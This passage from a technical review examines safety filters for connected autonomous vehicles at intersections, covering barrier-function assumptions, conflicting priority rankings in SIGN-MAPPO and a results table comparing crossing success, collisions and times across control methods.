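The barrier functions described earlier make stronger filters, but their guarantee holds only if the vehicle responds to its controls as the model predicts, other drivers stay within the limits the model assumes, and the positions are accurate enough. The 3.4-metre position error that remained after correction in Shi and colleagues' experiment changes the time-to-collision by about 0.7 seconds when the gap is closing at 5 m/s.

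When each vehicle runs its own filter, the filters may also produce conflicting results. In SIGN-MAPPO, every CAV computes the order of priority from the messages it has received. If two CAVs have received different messages, each can rank itself first.

Filters also make it difficult to tell how well the policy itself drives. These are Fan and colleagues' main results, from 45 episodes with perfectly ordinary drivers of all three styles:

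| Method | Vehicles that got through | Vehicles in collisions | Crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN-MAPPO | 97.5% | 0.10% | 35.3 |
| Existing mixed-traffic controller | 92.6% | 0.00% | 52.9 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 100% | 0.20% | 97.5 |
| First come, first served | 92.3% | 1.17% | 58.2 |
| MAPPO without graphs or intentions | 74.6% | 3.89% | 31.1 |
| MAPPO with attention | 73.0% | 6.68% | 30.0 |
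| Every CAV always chooses Go | 70.0% | 6.56% | 30.4 |

The crossing times count only vehicles that got through, which favours the last three methods. MAPPO with attention did hardly better than telling every CAV to go, so much of SIGN-MAPPO's advantage may come from its arbitration rules. These rules still changed 20% to 25% of the policy's decisions by the end of training. Fan and colleagues did not test the same rules with CAVs that always request Go. That comparison would show how much the learned policy adds.
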